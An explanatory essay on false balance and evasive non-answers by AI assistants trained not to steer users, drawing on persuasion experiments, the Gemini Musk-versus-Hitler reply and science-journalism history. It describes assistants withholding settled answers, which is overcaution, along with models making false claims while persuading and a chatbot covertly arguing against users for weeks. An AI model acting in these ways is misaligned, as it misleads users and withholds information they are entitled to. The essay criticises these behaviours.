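# False balance and evasive non-answers in AI assistants trained not to steer users

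## What restraint asks of an assistant, and two ways it fails

AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in conversation. People use them for homework and computer code, but also ask them about vaccines, money and politics, where an answer can change what someone believes or does. Most developers do not want their assistants to campaign on such subjects, so they write rules and train their models to follow them. Under these rules, assistants practice argumentative restraint, which means they limit how hard they argue for a conclusion so that users decide for themselves.

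Training an assistant not to steer users can go too far. The assistant may present a lopsided question as evenly split, which is false balance, or reply without giving the assessment the user asked for, which is an evasive non-answer. Either can look like fairness, and a user who does not already know the subject is unlikely to notice the problem.

What a good answer looks like depends on the question, and three questions cover much of the range:

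- "Does the MMR vaccine cause autism?" The vaccine protects against measles, mumps and rubella. This is a settled question, meaning that the evidence leaves one answer that a reasonable, informed person can hold. The answer is no.
- "Should I put my retirement savings into my employer's shares?" Only the user can make this decision, but the evidence is lopsided. A worker who does it can lose job and savings in the same bankruptcy, and spreading the money across many companies removes most of that risk. Details still matter, such as whether the employer sells its shares to staff at a discount and what other savings the worker has.
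- "Should the death penalty be abolished?" This is an open question: reasonable, informed people differ on it. Some of their disagreement is about facts, such as whether executions deter murder. Some is about values, such as whether any crime deserves death, and no study of deterrence will resolve that.

### Reasons for holding back

An assistant talks with a great many people at once. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its assistant Claude to behave, Askell and Carlsmith reason that an assistant nudging users towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. They worry about people depending too much on AI, and about opinion becoming more uniform. An assistant may repeat a bad argument in private to everyone who asks, without the rival views that would appear beside it in a newspaper's opinion pages.

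The assistant may also be wrong. Askell and Carlsmith concede that training is far from perfect and that a model could end up with mistaken views. This is a good reason for it to state its uncertainty accurately, but a weaker reason to withhold conclusions altogether, because the chance of error varies so much between questions. The chance is tiny for the vaccine question and considerable for any estimate of how many murders the death penalty prevents.

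There is now extensive evidence on persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. Across the conditions, the average effect was 9.4 points compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. In one of the experiments, a follow-up a month later found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

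The researchers also varied how the models argued. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be persuasive. But it also made the models less accurate. When a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims rather than the cause of the persuasion, since one model that was told to make things up was no more persuasive.

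AI models are more persuasive than skilled humans, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The strongest group was 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did paid research beforehand and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether the people being persuaded thought their partner had made things up.

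These results come from paid participants discussing a topic that researchers chose, and ordinary use looks different. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 people to use a working chatbot. For one group, the chatbot spent eight weeks covertly arguing against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. It never came up for 40% of this group, and the group's opinion moved by 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation at the end moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations.

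So a slant that an assistant slips into unrelated conversations probably has little effect on any one user. The danger is greater when the conversation is already about the disputed subject, as when a user asks whether to abolish the death penalty. A model can also sway users without being told to persuade them. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) describes an experiment from early 2024 in which Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues asked models only to talk about politics and include their own "subjective thoughts". Those conversations shifted voting intentions towards Joe Biden by up to two percentage points.

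### Force and content

An assistant can limit how hard it pushes a view, or it can limit what it tells the user about which way the evidence points and how strongly. Pushing means repeating a point, appealing to emotion, picking arguments to suit what it knows of the person, or raising the matter again when nobody asked. Assistants talk to many people, make mistakes and can be persuasive, and these are all good reasons not to push. They are much weaker reasons to withhold what the evidence shows, and they hardly count at all when the question is settled.

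On the savings question, an assistant can give the full content with little force by saying once, plainly, that putting everything into one company is a serious risk, explaining why, and then helping the user with whatever they decide. Describing pensioners ruined by a bankruptcy and raising the subject again the following week would add much more force but no content. Saying only that the choice depends on the user's goals and appetite for risk would restrain the content, leaving out the warning the user most needed.

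Tailoring an answer to the user can add either content or force. An assistant adds content when it uses someone's age and other savings to work out what the evidence implies for them, and force when it uses their anxieties to choose the argument most likely to move them.

Training an assistant to have no effect on opinions would go badly, as Stray, a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, explains. Developers could measure how far conversations shift people's views and adjust the model until the shift disappeared. But this training would penalize a change of mind for good reasons as much as a change for bad ones, so the model would learn to hide information, argue back or even lie to stop people changing their minds. A parent who believes that the MMR vaccine causes autism, and asks about it, ought to come away believing something else. Whether a change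 in users' views shows a failure of restraint therefore depends on what changed them.

Askell and Carlsmith similarly allow Claude to influence people with evidence, demonstrations, sound arguments, and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant, but they rule out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. They want Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, but say it may still share them and call false things false. They call deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy or to placate someone "epistemic cowardice" and count them as a breach of honesty.

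In persuasion experiments, the number of claims an AI made mattered far more than tailoring, which many people fear most. Tailoring added less than half a point on average in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message length and writing speed, it made about 12 and was no longer more persuasive than the debaters, who had by then had coaching. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

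It seems right to count the number of claims an assistant makes as a kind of force, because nobody can weigh 37 claims in a quarter of an hour. An assistant can make fewer claims without changing its conclusion by saying which way the evidence points, giving the best reasons, and leaving the rest until the user asks.

A chatbot is also more persuasive when it conceals its aim. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a persuasive chatbot. It moved them by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale when they saw no notice, and by 13.1 when a label identified it as AI. When the notice also disclosed the chatbot's aim and instructions, the shift fell to 6.3. Openly giving an assessment when asked is quite different from working towards an undisclosed conclusion.

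### False balance, evasion, refusal and hedging

False balance means presenting opposing views as more equally supported than the evidence warrants. The term comes from journalism, where reporters created it by giving both sides equal space. An evasive non-answer is a reply that leaves out the assessment the user asked for, even though the assistant could give one. Saying that nobody knows is therefore not evasive when it is true.

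A falsely balanced answer to the vaccine question might run:

> Researchers disagree about this. Some studies and many parents report a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, while health agencies maintain that the vaccine is safe. Both sides raise points worth considering.

An evasive one:

> Many parents care deeply about vaccine safety. Autism is a complex condition, and scientists are still studying its causes. A paediatrician can help you reach the decision that is right for your family.

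And one that is restrained but informative:

> No. Large studies covering more than a million children in total found that children who had the vaccine were no more likely to have autism than those who hadn't. The Lancet has retracted the 1998 paper that started the worry. If something in particular concerns you, I can go through it.

The falsely balanced answer misstates the evidence, and the evasive answer is accurate but never addresses the question. The informative answer gives a plain "no". It is restrained because it doesn't try to frighten the parent with measles or plead with them to book an appointment.

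False balance and evasive non-answers are distinct from refusal and hedging. In a refusal, the assistant says openly that it will not answer. Hedging is adding caveats, doubts or opposing points that weaken a claim, whether or not the evidence calls for them. Each of the four can occur without the others, though people often treat them all as one fault, excessive caution.

An answer can be falsely balanced without hedging, and a heavily hedged answer may be accurate. "The research on MMR and autism splits right down the middle, and anyone who tells you otherwise is not being straight with you" is confident and false. If someone asks whether the death penalty deters murder, an assistant should explain that the studies have serious weaknesses and that it cannot give a confident answer. The same caution does harm when a parent asks whether the MMR vaccine causes autism. "No study can ever completely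 rule out a link" is true of almost anything, but the parent will probably hear it as a warning.

Refusal can be the most honest of the four. Axios' *Google lays out behavior code for Gemini chatbot* (2024) reported that, under rules Google published in July 2024, Gemini should decline to say whom to vote for in the American presidential election and send people to Google's search engine. A user who gets that reply learns nothing about the candidates, which is a real drawback. But they know they haven't had an answer and need to look elsewhere, whereas someone who gets an evasive non-answer may well think they have heard all there is to say.

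An open question does not excuse evasion. A user who asks for the strongest argument on each side of the death penalty debate and gets two paragraphs on how sensitive the subject is has received an evasive non-answer. Presenting both arguments at full strength would not be false balance, because the question is open.

### Gemini, Elon Musk and Hitler

The best-known public case is a Gemini reply that the pollster Nate Silver posted on 25 February 2024. Gemini had been asked who had harmed society more, Elon Musk by tweeting memes or Hitler. According to BGR's *Social Justice Activism Has Made Google Gemini Into A Laughingstock*, it answered that it was "not possible to say". It noted that critics had called Musk's tweets insensitive and harmful, and that Hitler's actions had led to millions of deaths, then left each individual to decide.

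The evidence is a screenshot, and models do not give the same reply every time. BGR reported that other users got similar answers. The Wall Street Journal's *Google Mired in Controversy Over AI Chatbot Push* (2024) reported that the newspaper's reporters could not reproduce the exchange the next day on the paid version of Gemini, and that Google had no comment on the specific reply.

Gemini's reply fails in both ways. It withheld a verdict that Gemini had the facts to give, and it set the tweets beside the deaths as if the comparison were close. Because the question is a moral one, at least on its face, a rule requiring an assistant to stay neutral whenever values are involved would produce this reply, although no reasonable set of values makes the comparison difficult.

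Days earlier, Google had suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people after it produced historically inaccurate ones. On 27 February the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, sent staff a memo about the "problematic text and image responses". Albergotti (2024) printed it in full in *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'*. Pichai said the company had got it wrong and promised structural changes, new product guidelines, better launch procedures and more thorough testing. Albergotti thought nobody at Google had wanted Gemini to equate Musk with Hitler, and that an attempt to make the model less biased had misfired. That is plausible, but Google did not explain, in the memo or its public statement, how this particular answer came about.

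Google has since published *Our approach to the Gemini app*, which gives examples of how Gemini should respond. If a user asks whether North or South Dakota is the better state, Gemini should reply that people differ. If a user asks for arguments that the moon landing was fake, it should explain why the claim is not factual and include some of the popular arguments for it. When users ask for its "opinion" without giving their own, it should offer a range of views. The question about Musk and Hitler asks for something very like an opinion but also has a clear answer, and the guidance does not specify which of those facts should decide the reply.

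## What science journalism learned from giving both sides

Newspapers and broadcasters had to decide how to handle lopsided disputes long before AI developers did. For much of the twentieth century, American and British reporters followed a norm of balance, which meant quoting both sides of a dispute and giving them about the same attention. Critics came to think that the norm misled readers about subjects such as vaccines and climate change. Researchers have since counted how often newspapers balanced these stories and tested how they affect readers.

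### Why reporters adopted balance

The idea that news should be impartial is fairly recent. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *The Table of Media Bias Elements*, trace it to the news agencies of the mid-to-late nineteenth century, which sold facts to newspapers and left each paper to add its own comments. A slanted report was presumably hard to sell to papers of opposing politics. AI developers are in much the same position, since the same assistant has to serve customers of every political opinion.

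Balance also protects reporters from the charge of taking sides, because they can show that they quoted both parties at similar length. But the protection is weak. Menzner and Leidner cite a 2018 survey in which 22% of respondents thought the BBC had a left-wing bias and 18% thought it had a right-wing one. 41% of left-wing respondents saw it as leaning right, and 50% of right-wing respondents saw it as leaning left. A developer who judged an assistant's fairness by counting complaints would partly be measuring the users' politics.

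Balance is also attractive because it spares a non-expert from judging. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) quotes two earlier researchers who called it "a surrogate for validity checks". Most reporters have neither the time nor the training to check a scientific claim, so they find someone who disputes it and let readers decide. This works tolerably well for a dispute over taxes, where readers can apply their own values, but badly for a dispute over what is warming the planet, because most readers know even less about the subject than the reporter does.

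### How organised interests used it

If reporters always look for a second side, anyone who can supply one will get coverage. American cigarette companies took advantage of this in January 1954, soon after an experiment had produced tumours in mice with tobacco tar. They placed an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers stressing that the authorities did not agree on the cause of lung cancer, and set up a research committee that reporters could go to for a second opinion. A 1969 memo at Brown & Williamson, a cigarette maker, described doubt as "our product". In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (2017), John Cook and colleagues prepared people for a falsely balanced climate article by explaining how the tobacco industry had used the same strategy to confuse the public.

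Opponents of action on global warming made similar plans. Boykoff and Boykoff describe a draft proposal that reached the press in 1998. The group behind it came from oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy organisations, and met at the American Petroleum Institute's office in Washington. It wanted to recruit scientists who shared the industry's views, train them in public relations, and spend $600,000 on reaching science writers, editors and television correspondents. One of its measures of success was the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science, which could rise even if no scientists changed their minds.

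Campaigners without much money could also exploit journalists' commitment to balance. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield held a press conference about his Lancet paper, which speculated that the MMR vaccine might be linked to autism. David Robert Grimes recounts in *A dangerous balancing act* (2019) that science and health writers saw how weak the evidence was and mostly left the story alone. Activists then took it to writers with no scientific training, as a human-interest story, and urged them to report "both sides". At one point a tenth of all British science stories were about MMR, and journalists from outside science wrote more than 80% of those. The damage came from balanced reporting by journalists who could not judge the claim.

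### What the newspapers printed

Boykoff and Boykoff measured the problem with a content analysis, which sorts articles into categories according to fixed rules. They searched the Wall Street Journal, the Los Angeles Times, the New York Times and the Washington Post for articles from 1988 to 2002 containing "global warming", leaving out editorials, opinion columns and letters. They drew a sample of 636 from the 3,543 news stories they found. In a trial run, the two sorted articles separately and agreed 93% of the time.

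Of the sampled stories, 340 dealt with whether humans were contributing to the warming. Just over half (52.65%) gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing and the view that natural fluctuations alone explained the warming. Another 35.29% mentioned both views but emphasised the human contribution, which Boykoff and Boykoff considered closest to the science. Only the human contribution appeared in 5.88%, and 6.18% emphasised doubts about it. In 1988 and 1989 most stories had stressed the human role. This changed around 1990, when the subject became politically contested and a small group of sceptics began to appear regularly in the news.

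The study compares every year's coverage with the same scientific consensus, although the science became much more certain over the period. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, reported that the warming so far was about the size of natural variation. It first reported a "discernible" human influence in the mid-1990s. A balanced story was therefore much closer to the evidence in 1990 than in 2002.

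Boykoff and Boykoff also coded 367 stories on what to do about global warming. They found that 78.20% gave roughly equal attention to courses of action ranging from cautious and voluntary to urgent and mandatory, and they counted this as bias too, on the grounds that scientists broadly agreed on immediate, mandatory action. *Boykoff Revisited* (2008), a post on the science and journalism blog Inkstain, accepts that the paper found real problems in how reporters described the science, but objects that it confuses what the science says with what ought to be done. The objection seems right, because whether a government should force companies to cut emissions depends partly on who should bear the cost and how much risk is acceptable, and informed people differ on both. The 78% figure therefore should not be quoted as a measure of false balance.

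An assistant can easily make the same mistake by treating climate change as a single question. Whether humans are warming the climate is settled, but whether there should be a carbon tax is open, and a user may ask about both in one conversation. An assistant that considers the whole topic controversial will hedge about the cause of warming. If it considers the whole topic settled, it will argue for one side on the tax.

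People still cite the 2004 figures as if they described current reporting. In *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (2021), McAllister, Daly and colleagues checked whether the problem had persisted. They took 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Two people coded each article independently. Of the 2,662 articles that took a view on the causes of climate change, 90% conveyed the scientific consensus.

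| | Boykoff and Boykoff | McAllister and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 1988–2002 | 2005–2019 |
| Newspapers | 4, all American | 17, in five countries |
| Kinds of article | News stories only | News, editorials and letters |
| Articles on causes | 340 | 2,662 |
| Human role emphasised, or the only view given | 41% | 90% |
| Roughly equal weight | 53% | 6% |
| Human role doubted or denied | 6% | 4% |

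The fall from 53% to 6% is only a rough comparison, because the two studies used different newspapers and different kinds of article. Editorials and letters do not have to follow the norm of balance. An article could also count as accurate just by taking human-caused warming for granted, as in a report on a senator's plans for an emissions bill. But the fall is far too large for these details to explain. The New York Times and the Washington Post, which appear in both samples, gave both sides roughly equal weight in only 6.9% and 3.9% of their articles in the later period.

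Accuracy still varied between papers, from 97% in the Toronto Star to 71% in Canada's National Post. Most of the National Post's inaccurate articles took the wrong side instead of giving both sides equal weight. A fifth of its coverage denied or played down the human role, while about a tenth gave the two views equal weight. Britain's Daily Mail and Mail on Sunday showed a similar pattern. An editor could eliminate false balance and still publish inaccurate articles that take the wrong side.

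The figures on vaccine reporting are harder to use. *Sticking with the truth* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2013) cites a study by Christopher Clarke that classed 60% of British and 49% of American articles about vaccines and autism between 1998 and 2006 as balanced. But Clarke counted articles that mentioned neither view as balanced, along with those that mentioned both, so the share that set one side against the other must have been smaller.

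Journalists who learned to avoid false balance on one subject have not necessarily learned to recognise it on another. In September 2025 President Trump warned pregnant women against paracetamol, citing a link with autism. The review *Paracetamol in pregnancy* criticises news coverage that presented his warnings and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid.

### What balanced stories did to readers

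Researchers gave people different versions of a story and compared what they believed afterwards, because counting articles cannot show whether anyone was misinformed.

Graham Dixon and Clarke ran two such experiments on vaccines. In *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013), they randomly assigned 320 undergraduates to read claims both for and against a link with autism, only the claims for it, only the claims against it, or an article unrelated to health. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines are safe, more likely to think that experts were unsure, and less likely to intend to vaccinate their future children.

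The other experiment used the same four kinds of article with 327 participants. *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science* (Dixon and Clarke, 2013) reports that readers of the balanced version were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to believe that medical experts were divided. The belief about experts statistically accounted for the loss of certainty, which suggests that readers inferred from the article's balanced format that experts disagreed. This is plausible but not conclusive, since someone who has begun to doubt a vaccine may then assume that experts doubt it too.

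If an article quotes two camps without indicating their size, readers can arguably be forgiven for guessing that they are similar in size, and supplying the numbers might correct that guess. *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) tested whether numbers are enough. The study showed 393 American adults how a panel of leading economists had voted on one of four statements. For example, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel-economy standards, 5% were uncertain and 2% disagreed. Some participants saw only these percentages. The others also read a short comment from an economist on each side, labelled as agreeing or disagreeing.

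The two comments made people see less agreement among the economists, even though the exact split was shown on the same screen. This happened almost entirely for statements with a strong consensus, and the comments hardly changed ratings where the panel was divided. Participants who had read the comments were also less likely to say that the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. Putting the percentages before or after the comments made no difference to how much agreement people saw. The effect was modest. The interaction between comments and level of consensus explained about 3% of the variation in agreement ratings left after accounting for the other factors.

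Koehler had already found a similar effect with film reviews. Participants saw how many critics had liked, disliked or been lukewarm about each of ten films, and estimated the film's overall score on a review website. Those who also read an extract from the best and the worst review distinguished less sharply between acclaimed and mediocre films, by 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations in three experiments. The effect was largest when participants had to rate each extract and so could not skip it.

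The extracts barely changed people's estimates. In the first film experiment, the acclaimed films averaged 88.4 out of 100 with the extracts and 90.0 without them. The last experiment also asked how far the critics had agreed in general, and the extracts lowered those answers by about one standard deviation. People could read a score off a table quite well and still come away thinking that the experts often disagreed. An assistant that correctly reports a 97% consensus and then writes a paragraph for each side may well have the same effect, although a strong statement of the consensus does help, according to Northwestern University's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting*.

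Other results are less clear. Koehler mentions one earlier experiment in which a dissenting expert's comment had no reliable effect, and another in which conflicting articles raised uncertainty on one issue and lowered it on a second. His own topics were unnamed films and economic questions on which participants were unlikely to hold strong views, so the effect may differ on a subject as charged as vaccines. In *The effects of scientific messages and narratives about vaccination*, a news story about a child who suffered a side effect significantly affected only one outcome when participants read it on its own.

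Harm across a whole population is even harder to establish. Inkstain's *The Media and Climate Change* (2005) cites surveys showing that, after more than a decade of balanced coverage, the American public accepted that greenhouse gases were changing the climate. CJR cites a study which found that American MMR vaccination rates began to fall before the press took much interest in the autism claim, but the same article also reports British studies linking coverage to falling vaccination. The experiments show that a balanced story can change what people believe just after reading it, which is reason enough to avoid the format on settled questions. They do not show that newspapers caused the vaccine scare or delayed action on climate change.

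### How the BBC changed its practice

The BBC's duty to be impartial made it a natural place for the argument over balance. In 2011 its governing body, the BBC Trust, published the geneticist Steve Jones's review of the BBC's science coverage. Jones thought the coverage was good overall but found that the BBC sometimes applied its impartiality rules too rigidly and gave marginal opinions too much attention. The BBC then began running workshops for its journalists. Koehler reports that in 2014 the Trust told programme-makers to try to establish where the weight of scientific agreement lies and make that clear to audiences.

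In weight-of-evidence reporting, the journalist may still quote a dissenter, but adds a sentence telling the audience how strongly the evidence or expert opinion favours each side. The American broadcaster NPR put a similar rule in its ethics handbook in 2012. Under this approach, impartiality depends on the accuracy of the overall picture rather than the amount of airtime, so the journalist has to find out where the evidence or expert opinion lies.

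The change was slow to reach every programme. In August 2017 the BBC's main morning radio programme let the former chancellor Nigel Lawson say, unchallenged, that average world temperatures had fallen slightly over the previous decade. Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator, ruled the following April that the broadcast had broken its accuracy rules. In September 2018 the climate website Carbon Brief published guidance in which the BBC admitted to its staff that it got climate coverage wrong too often. The BBC told them that impartiality did not require including outright deniers, just as a sports report does not need someone to deny the result of a football match.

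The guidance said that sceptics might still belong in debates about how fast the climate will change or what governments should do, provided that interviewers challenged them properly. The 2004 study's figures on action do not make this distinction, but a rule for an assistant could make it in much the same way. Seven years after the Jones review, the BBC still had to tell its staff specifically how to handle climate sceptics, which suggests that a general instruction to respect the evidence is not enough by itself.

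### The defence of balance

Some defenders of balanced coverage had a stake in it. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which Boykoff and Boykoff identify as an industry lobby group, replied to their study in *Journalistic Balancing Act?*, accusing them of making a case for censorship on behalf of special interests. But the worry that "false balance" can become an excuse for leaving out unwelcome views could be valid regardless of who raises it.

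Liz Spayd, who examined readers' complaints as public editor of the New York Times, feared that accusations of false balance would discourage journalists from holding powerful people to account. Her September 2016 column *The Truth About 'False Balance'* responded to the many readers who objected that the Times was investigating Hillary Clinton's emails and family foundation as vigorously as it investigated Donald Trump, which they said implied that the two candidates were equally flawed. Spayd answered that these critics wanted reporters to apply their own moral and ideological judgments. She also noticed that people mostly made the accusation in support of liberal causes and candidates.

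Her argument is strongest for the kind of case she chose. How much a careless email system should count against a candidate, compared with the other candidate's faults, depends heavily on what a voter cares about, so the question is more like the death penalty than vaccines. Even there, a newspaper has to make judgments, because it decides how many stories to run and what to put on the front page, and giving two scandals equal prominence is also a decision about their importance. Her argument is much weaker on MMR and autism, because reporting what the large studies found requires no ideology, and a reader of any politics can check it.

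A better reason for caution is that reporters and experts sometimes dismiss a claim too soon. CJR describes a Finnish researcher who endured months of ridicule and accusations from colleagues while trying to show that Pandemrix, a flu vaccine, was linked to an outbreak of narcolepsy among European children. Other studies then confirmed the link. Some scientists told Reuters that Wakefield's false alarm about another vaccine had made them slower to believe reports of vaccine side effects, and very few British or American reporters covered the Pandemrix story.

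Something similar happened with the origin of COVID-19. In February 2020 a group of scientists published a letter in the Lancet condemning "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin. The Washington Post reported that a senator who had raised the possibility of a laboratory origin was repeating a debunked theory. The newspaper corrected the story more than a year later, on the grounds that the virus's origin had not been determined in 2020 or since. By early 2025 American intelligence agencies were divided. The FBI, the Department of Energy and the CIA leaned towards a laboratory accident, the last two with low confidence, while others favoured natural spread from animals.

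These cases are reasons not to declare a question settled before anyone has done the work, but they don't justify giving each side equal space. To be accurate in February 2020, a journalist needed to explain that the virus's origin was unknown, that many virologists thought a natural one more likely, and that nobody had ruled out a laboratory accident. A weight-of-evidence statement can include all of that, as well as the fact that there is little evidence to weigh. Keeping a question open too long also does harm. In 2005 CJR itself ran a piece urging journalists not to close the debate yet over thimerosal, a vaccine preservative that campaigners blamed for autism, even though the Institute of Medicine had rejected the link the year before.

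### How far the comparison goes

The pressures that led journalists to give both sides also apply to AI developers. Their customers disagree about politics, public accusations of bias are damaging, and two paragraphs of equal length are easy to defend. But the excuse that a non-expert cannot judge is much weaker for an assistant, which can summarise the main studies of MMR and autism in seconds and usually knows more about them than the newspaper columnists who spread the scare. When a claim is new, as the Pandemrix claim once was, the assistant has less evidence to go on and should say so.

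A newspaper quotes rival sources, while an assistant speaks in one voice. Readers who see that doubts about climate science come from an oil company's spokesman can discount them. If an assistant writes only that "some experts question this", it repeats the doubt in its own words and readers can't see where it came from. An assistant does have one advantage. Many news reporters feel unable to state a conclusion without finding someone to quote, but an assistant has no such convention to follow, so it can say that the vaccine does not cause autism. Koehler's participants read comments from two separate people, so his results may not hold, or may differ in size, when one speaker describes both positions.

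Users can also question an assistant, unlike a newspaper. Someone who gets a balanced answer about MMR can ask which side has the better evidence, and a good assistant will then correct the false impression. But the user has to suspect that something is missing, and Dixon and Clarke's experiments suggest that many would conclude instead that the experts are divided. The chance to ask more therefore justifies a short first answer better than a misleading one. On the savings question, follow-up questions also let the assistant fit its answer to the worker.

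Balancing a settled question and dismissing a true claim too early both do more harm at scale. McAllister and colleagues found newspapers in the same country at opposite ends of their accuracy range, so a Canadian reader of the National Post could find a more accurate account in the Toronto Star. A popular assistant that makes either error makes it everywhere at once, which is a strong reason for it to describe how firm the evidence is and to mention serious work on the other side. An assistant's errors may be easier to correct, though, because a developer can revise one set of instructions, even if the model does not always follow them, while the BBC had to retrain a large staff over several years.

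Journalists proposed ignoring bad claims, but this remedy does not work for AI assistants. CJR reports that when the New York Times Magazine profiled Wakefield in 2011, some critics thought reporters should stop paying attention to him. An editor can decide that a bad claim deserves no coverage, but a claim usually reaches an assistant because a user has just asked about it, and saying nothing about the evidence would be an evasive non-answer.

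The history of organised doubt probably matters more for assistants than it did for newspapers. Language models learn from text that probably includes decades of balanced articles, planted doubts and campaign material. The planners of 1998 wanted to raise the share of articles that questioned climate science. An assistant that judged how contested a question is by how often people argue about it would treat the results of such campaigns as evidence.

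## Why an answer can mislead when every sentence in it is true

A falsely balanced answer can consist entirely of true statements. For example, an assistant might say, "Some parents believe the MMR vaccine caused their child's autism. Health agencies say the vaccine is safe." Both sentences are true, but a parent who reads them could easily infer that the matter is in dispute, based on assumptions about why anyone would answer that way.

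### What readers infer from equal treatment

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of these inferences in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He treated conversation as a cooperative activity in which listeners expect speakers to give as much information as the exchange requires and no more, to say only what they believe and have evidence for, to stay relevant, and to be clear and brief. Listeners use these expectations to work out what a speaker must mean. Grice used the term "implicature" for what a listener reasonably infers from how a speaker puts something, beyond its literal content.

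One of his examples is a reference for a pupil who has applied for a philosophy job. The teacher writes only that the pupil's English is excellent and his attendance regular. The reader knows that the teacher could say more and that a reference ought to discuss philosophy. The reader therefore concludes that the pupil is no good at philosophy, even though the letter contains no false statement or criticism.

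A parent who asks whether the MMR vaccine causes autism, and gets one paragraph for each side, can reason in much the same way:

1. I asked which answer is right, and the assistant is trying to help me.
2. It knows the research, so it would know if one side were far stronger.
3. Nothing would be more useful to me than that fact, so a helpful speaker who knew it would say so.
4. The assistant didn't say so, and gave each side equal room.
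5. So the two sides must be close.

This reasoning is sensible, and with a knowledgeable friend it would usually lead to the truth. It goes wrong at step 3 because developers have trained the assistant to withhold the fact a helpful speaker would volunteer. The parent can't tell this from the answer.

The inference also depends on the request. A student who asks for the best argument on each side of the death penalty debate knows why the answer has two halves, and has no reason to read anything into their equal length. The parent asked for a verdict, so the obvious explanation for the two halves is that the two sides are about equally strong.

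"There are many views on this" can mislead in a slightly different way. Grice imagines someone planning a holiday who asks where a friend lives and is told "Somewhere in the South of France". The reply is less specific than the traveller needs, so the traveller infers that the speaker doesn't know which town. Similarly, a user who is told that there are many views on whether vaccines cause autism can infer that nobody knows which view is right.

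Hardly any sensible goals would justify putting all of one's savings into an employer's shares, but answering the savings question with "It depends on your goals and appetite for risk" suggests that a fair number would. The phrase does no harm if the assistant then explains what the decision depends on, and how.

Grice's account also helps explain why refusal misleads less than evasion. When a speaker openly opts out of the exchange, for example by saying "my lips are sealed", the listener has no reason to draw conclusions about the subject. A speaker can also cancel an implicature by adding words that rule it out, as an assistant does when it describes both positions on MMR and adds that nearly all the evidence is on one side. The cancellation may be incomplete, as it was for Koehler's participants, even though they could see the economists' exact vote.

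A theory about human intentions can apply to a language model even if the model intends nothing. To draw the inference, the user only has to expect that the answer would have looked different if the evidence had been different, and anyone who consults an assistant for information expects that.

### Counting arguments instead of weighing them

A reader may also go wrong by giving each argument the same weight. A made-up example in odds shows how large the error can be. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and a reader starts out thinking them equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. One piece of evidence is 50 times as likely to turn up if A is true as if B is true. Another, independent of it, is 1.5 times as likely to turn up if B is true. The reader should multiply the odds by 50 and divide by 1.5:

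1 × 50 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 33

The odds are now about 33 to 1 in favour of A, a probability of 97%, but a reader who counts one point for each side stays at 50%.

An assistant could describe both pieces of evidence accurately, in a paragraph each, and leave this reader 47 percentage points away from the right answer. The reader also needs to know how strong each piece is, which the numbers 50 and 1.5 would show. Few real arguments come with such numbers, but an assistant can still say in words that one consideration is nearly decisive and the other is slight.

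Weak points add up when they are independent. Five separate points against A, each with a strength of 1.5, would lower the odds to about 6.6 to 1, or 87%. Readers should be told about that drop, but A is still much more likely. Someone who only counted the points would see five against one and choose B. Often the five points are versions of the same doubt, such as five ways of saying that no study is perfect, and then they should count only once.

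### How minor points weaken a strong one

Extra points can also mislead when they support the same side as the main one. By the arithmetic above, adding a 1.5 to 1 point to a 50 to 1 point in the same direction should give 75 to 1. But people often behave as if they were averaging the arguments. Someone who averaged these two (using the geometric mean, which suits odds) would arrive at about 8.7 to 1, and would be less convinced than someone who had heard only the strong point. Psychologists call this the dilution effect.

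In 1981, Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Richard Lemley showed that irrelevant details can make people's predictions less extreme. They asked people to predict a student's grades. People made confident predictions when told that the student studied 3 or 31 hours a week. When they also learned something irrelevant, such as how many plants he kept, their predictions were more moderate, sometimes much more so. Tetlock and Boettger repeated the experiment in *Accountability* (1989) and got the same result. Participants who knew only the hours of study predicted grades 0.575 points away from the average of 3.0. Those who were also given irrelevant details, such as that he played tennis a few times a month, predicted grades only 0.315 points away.

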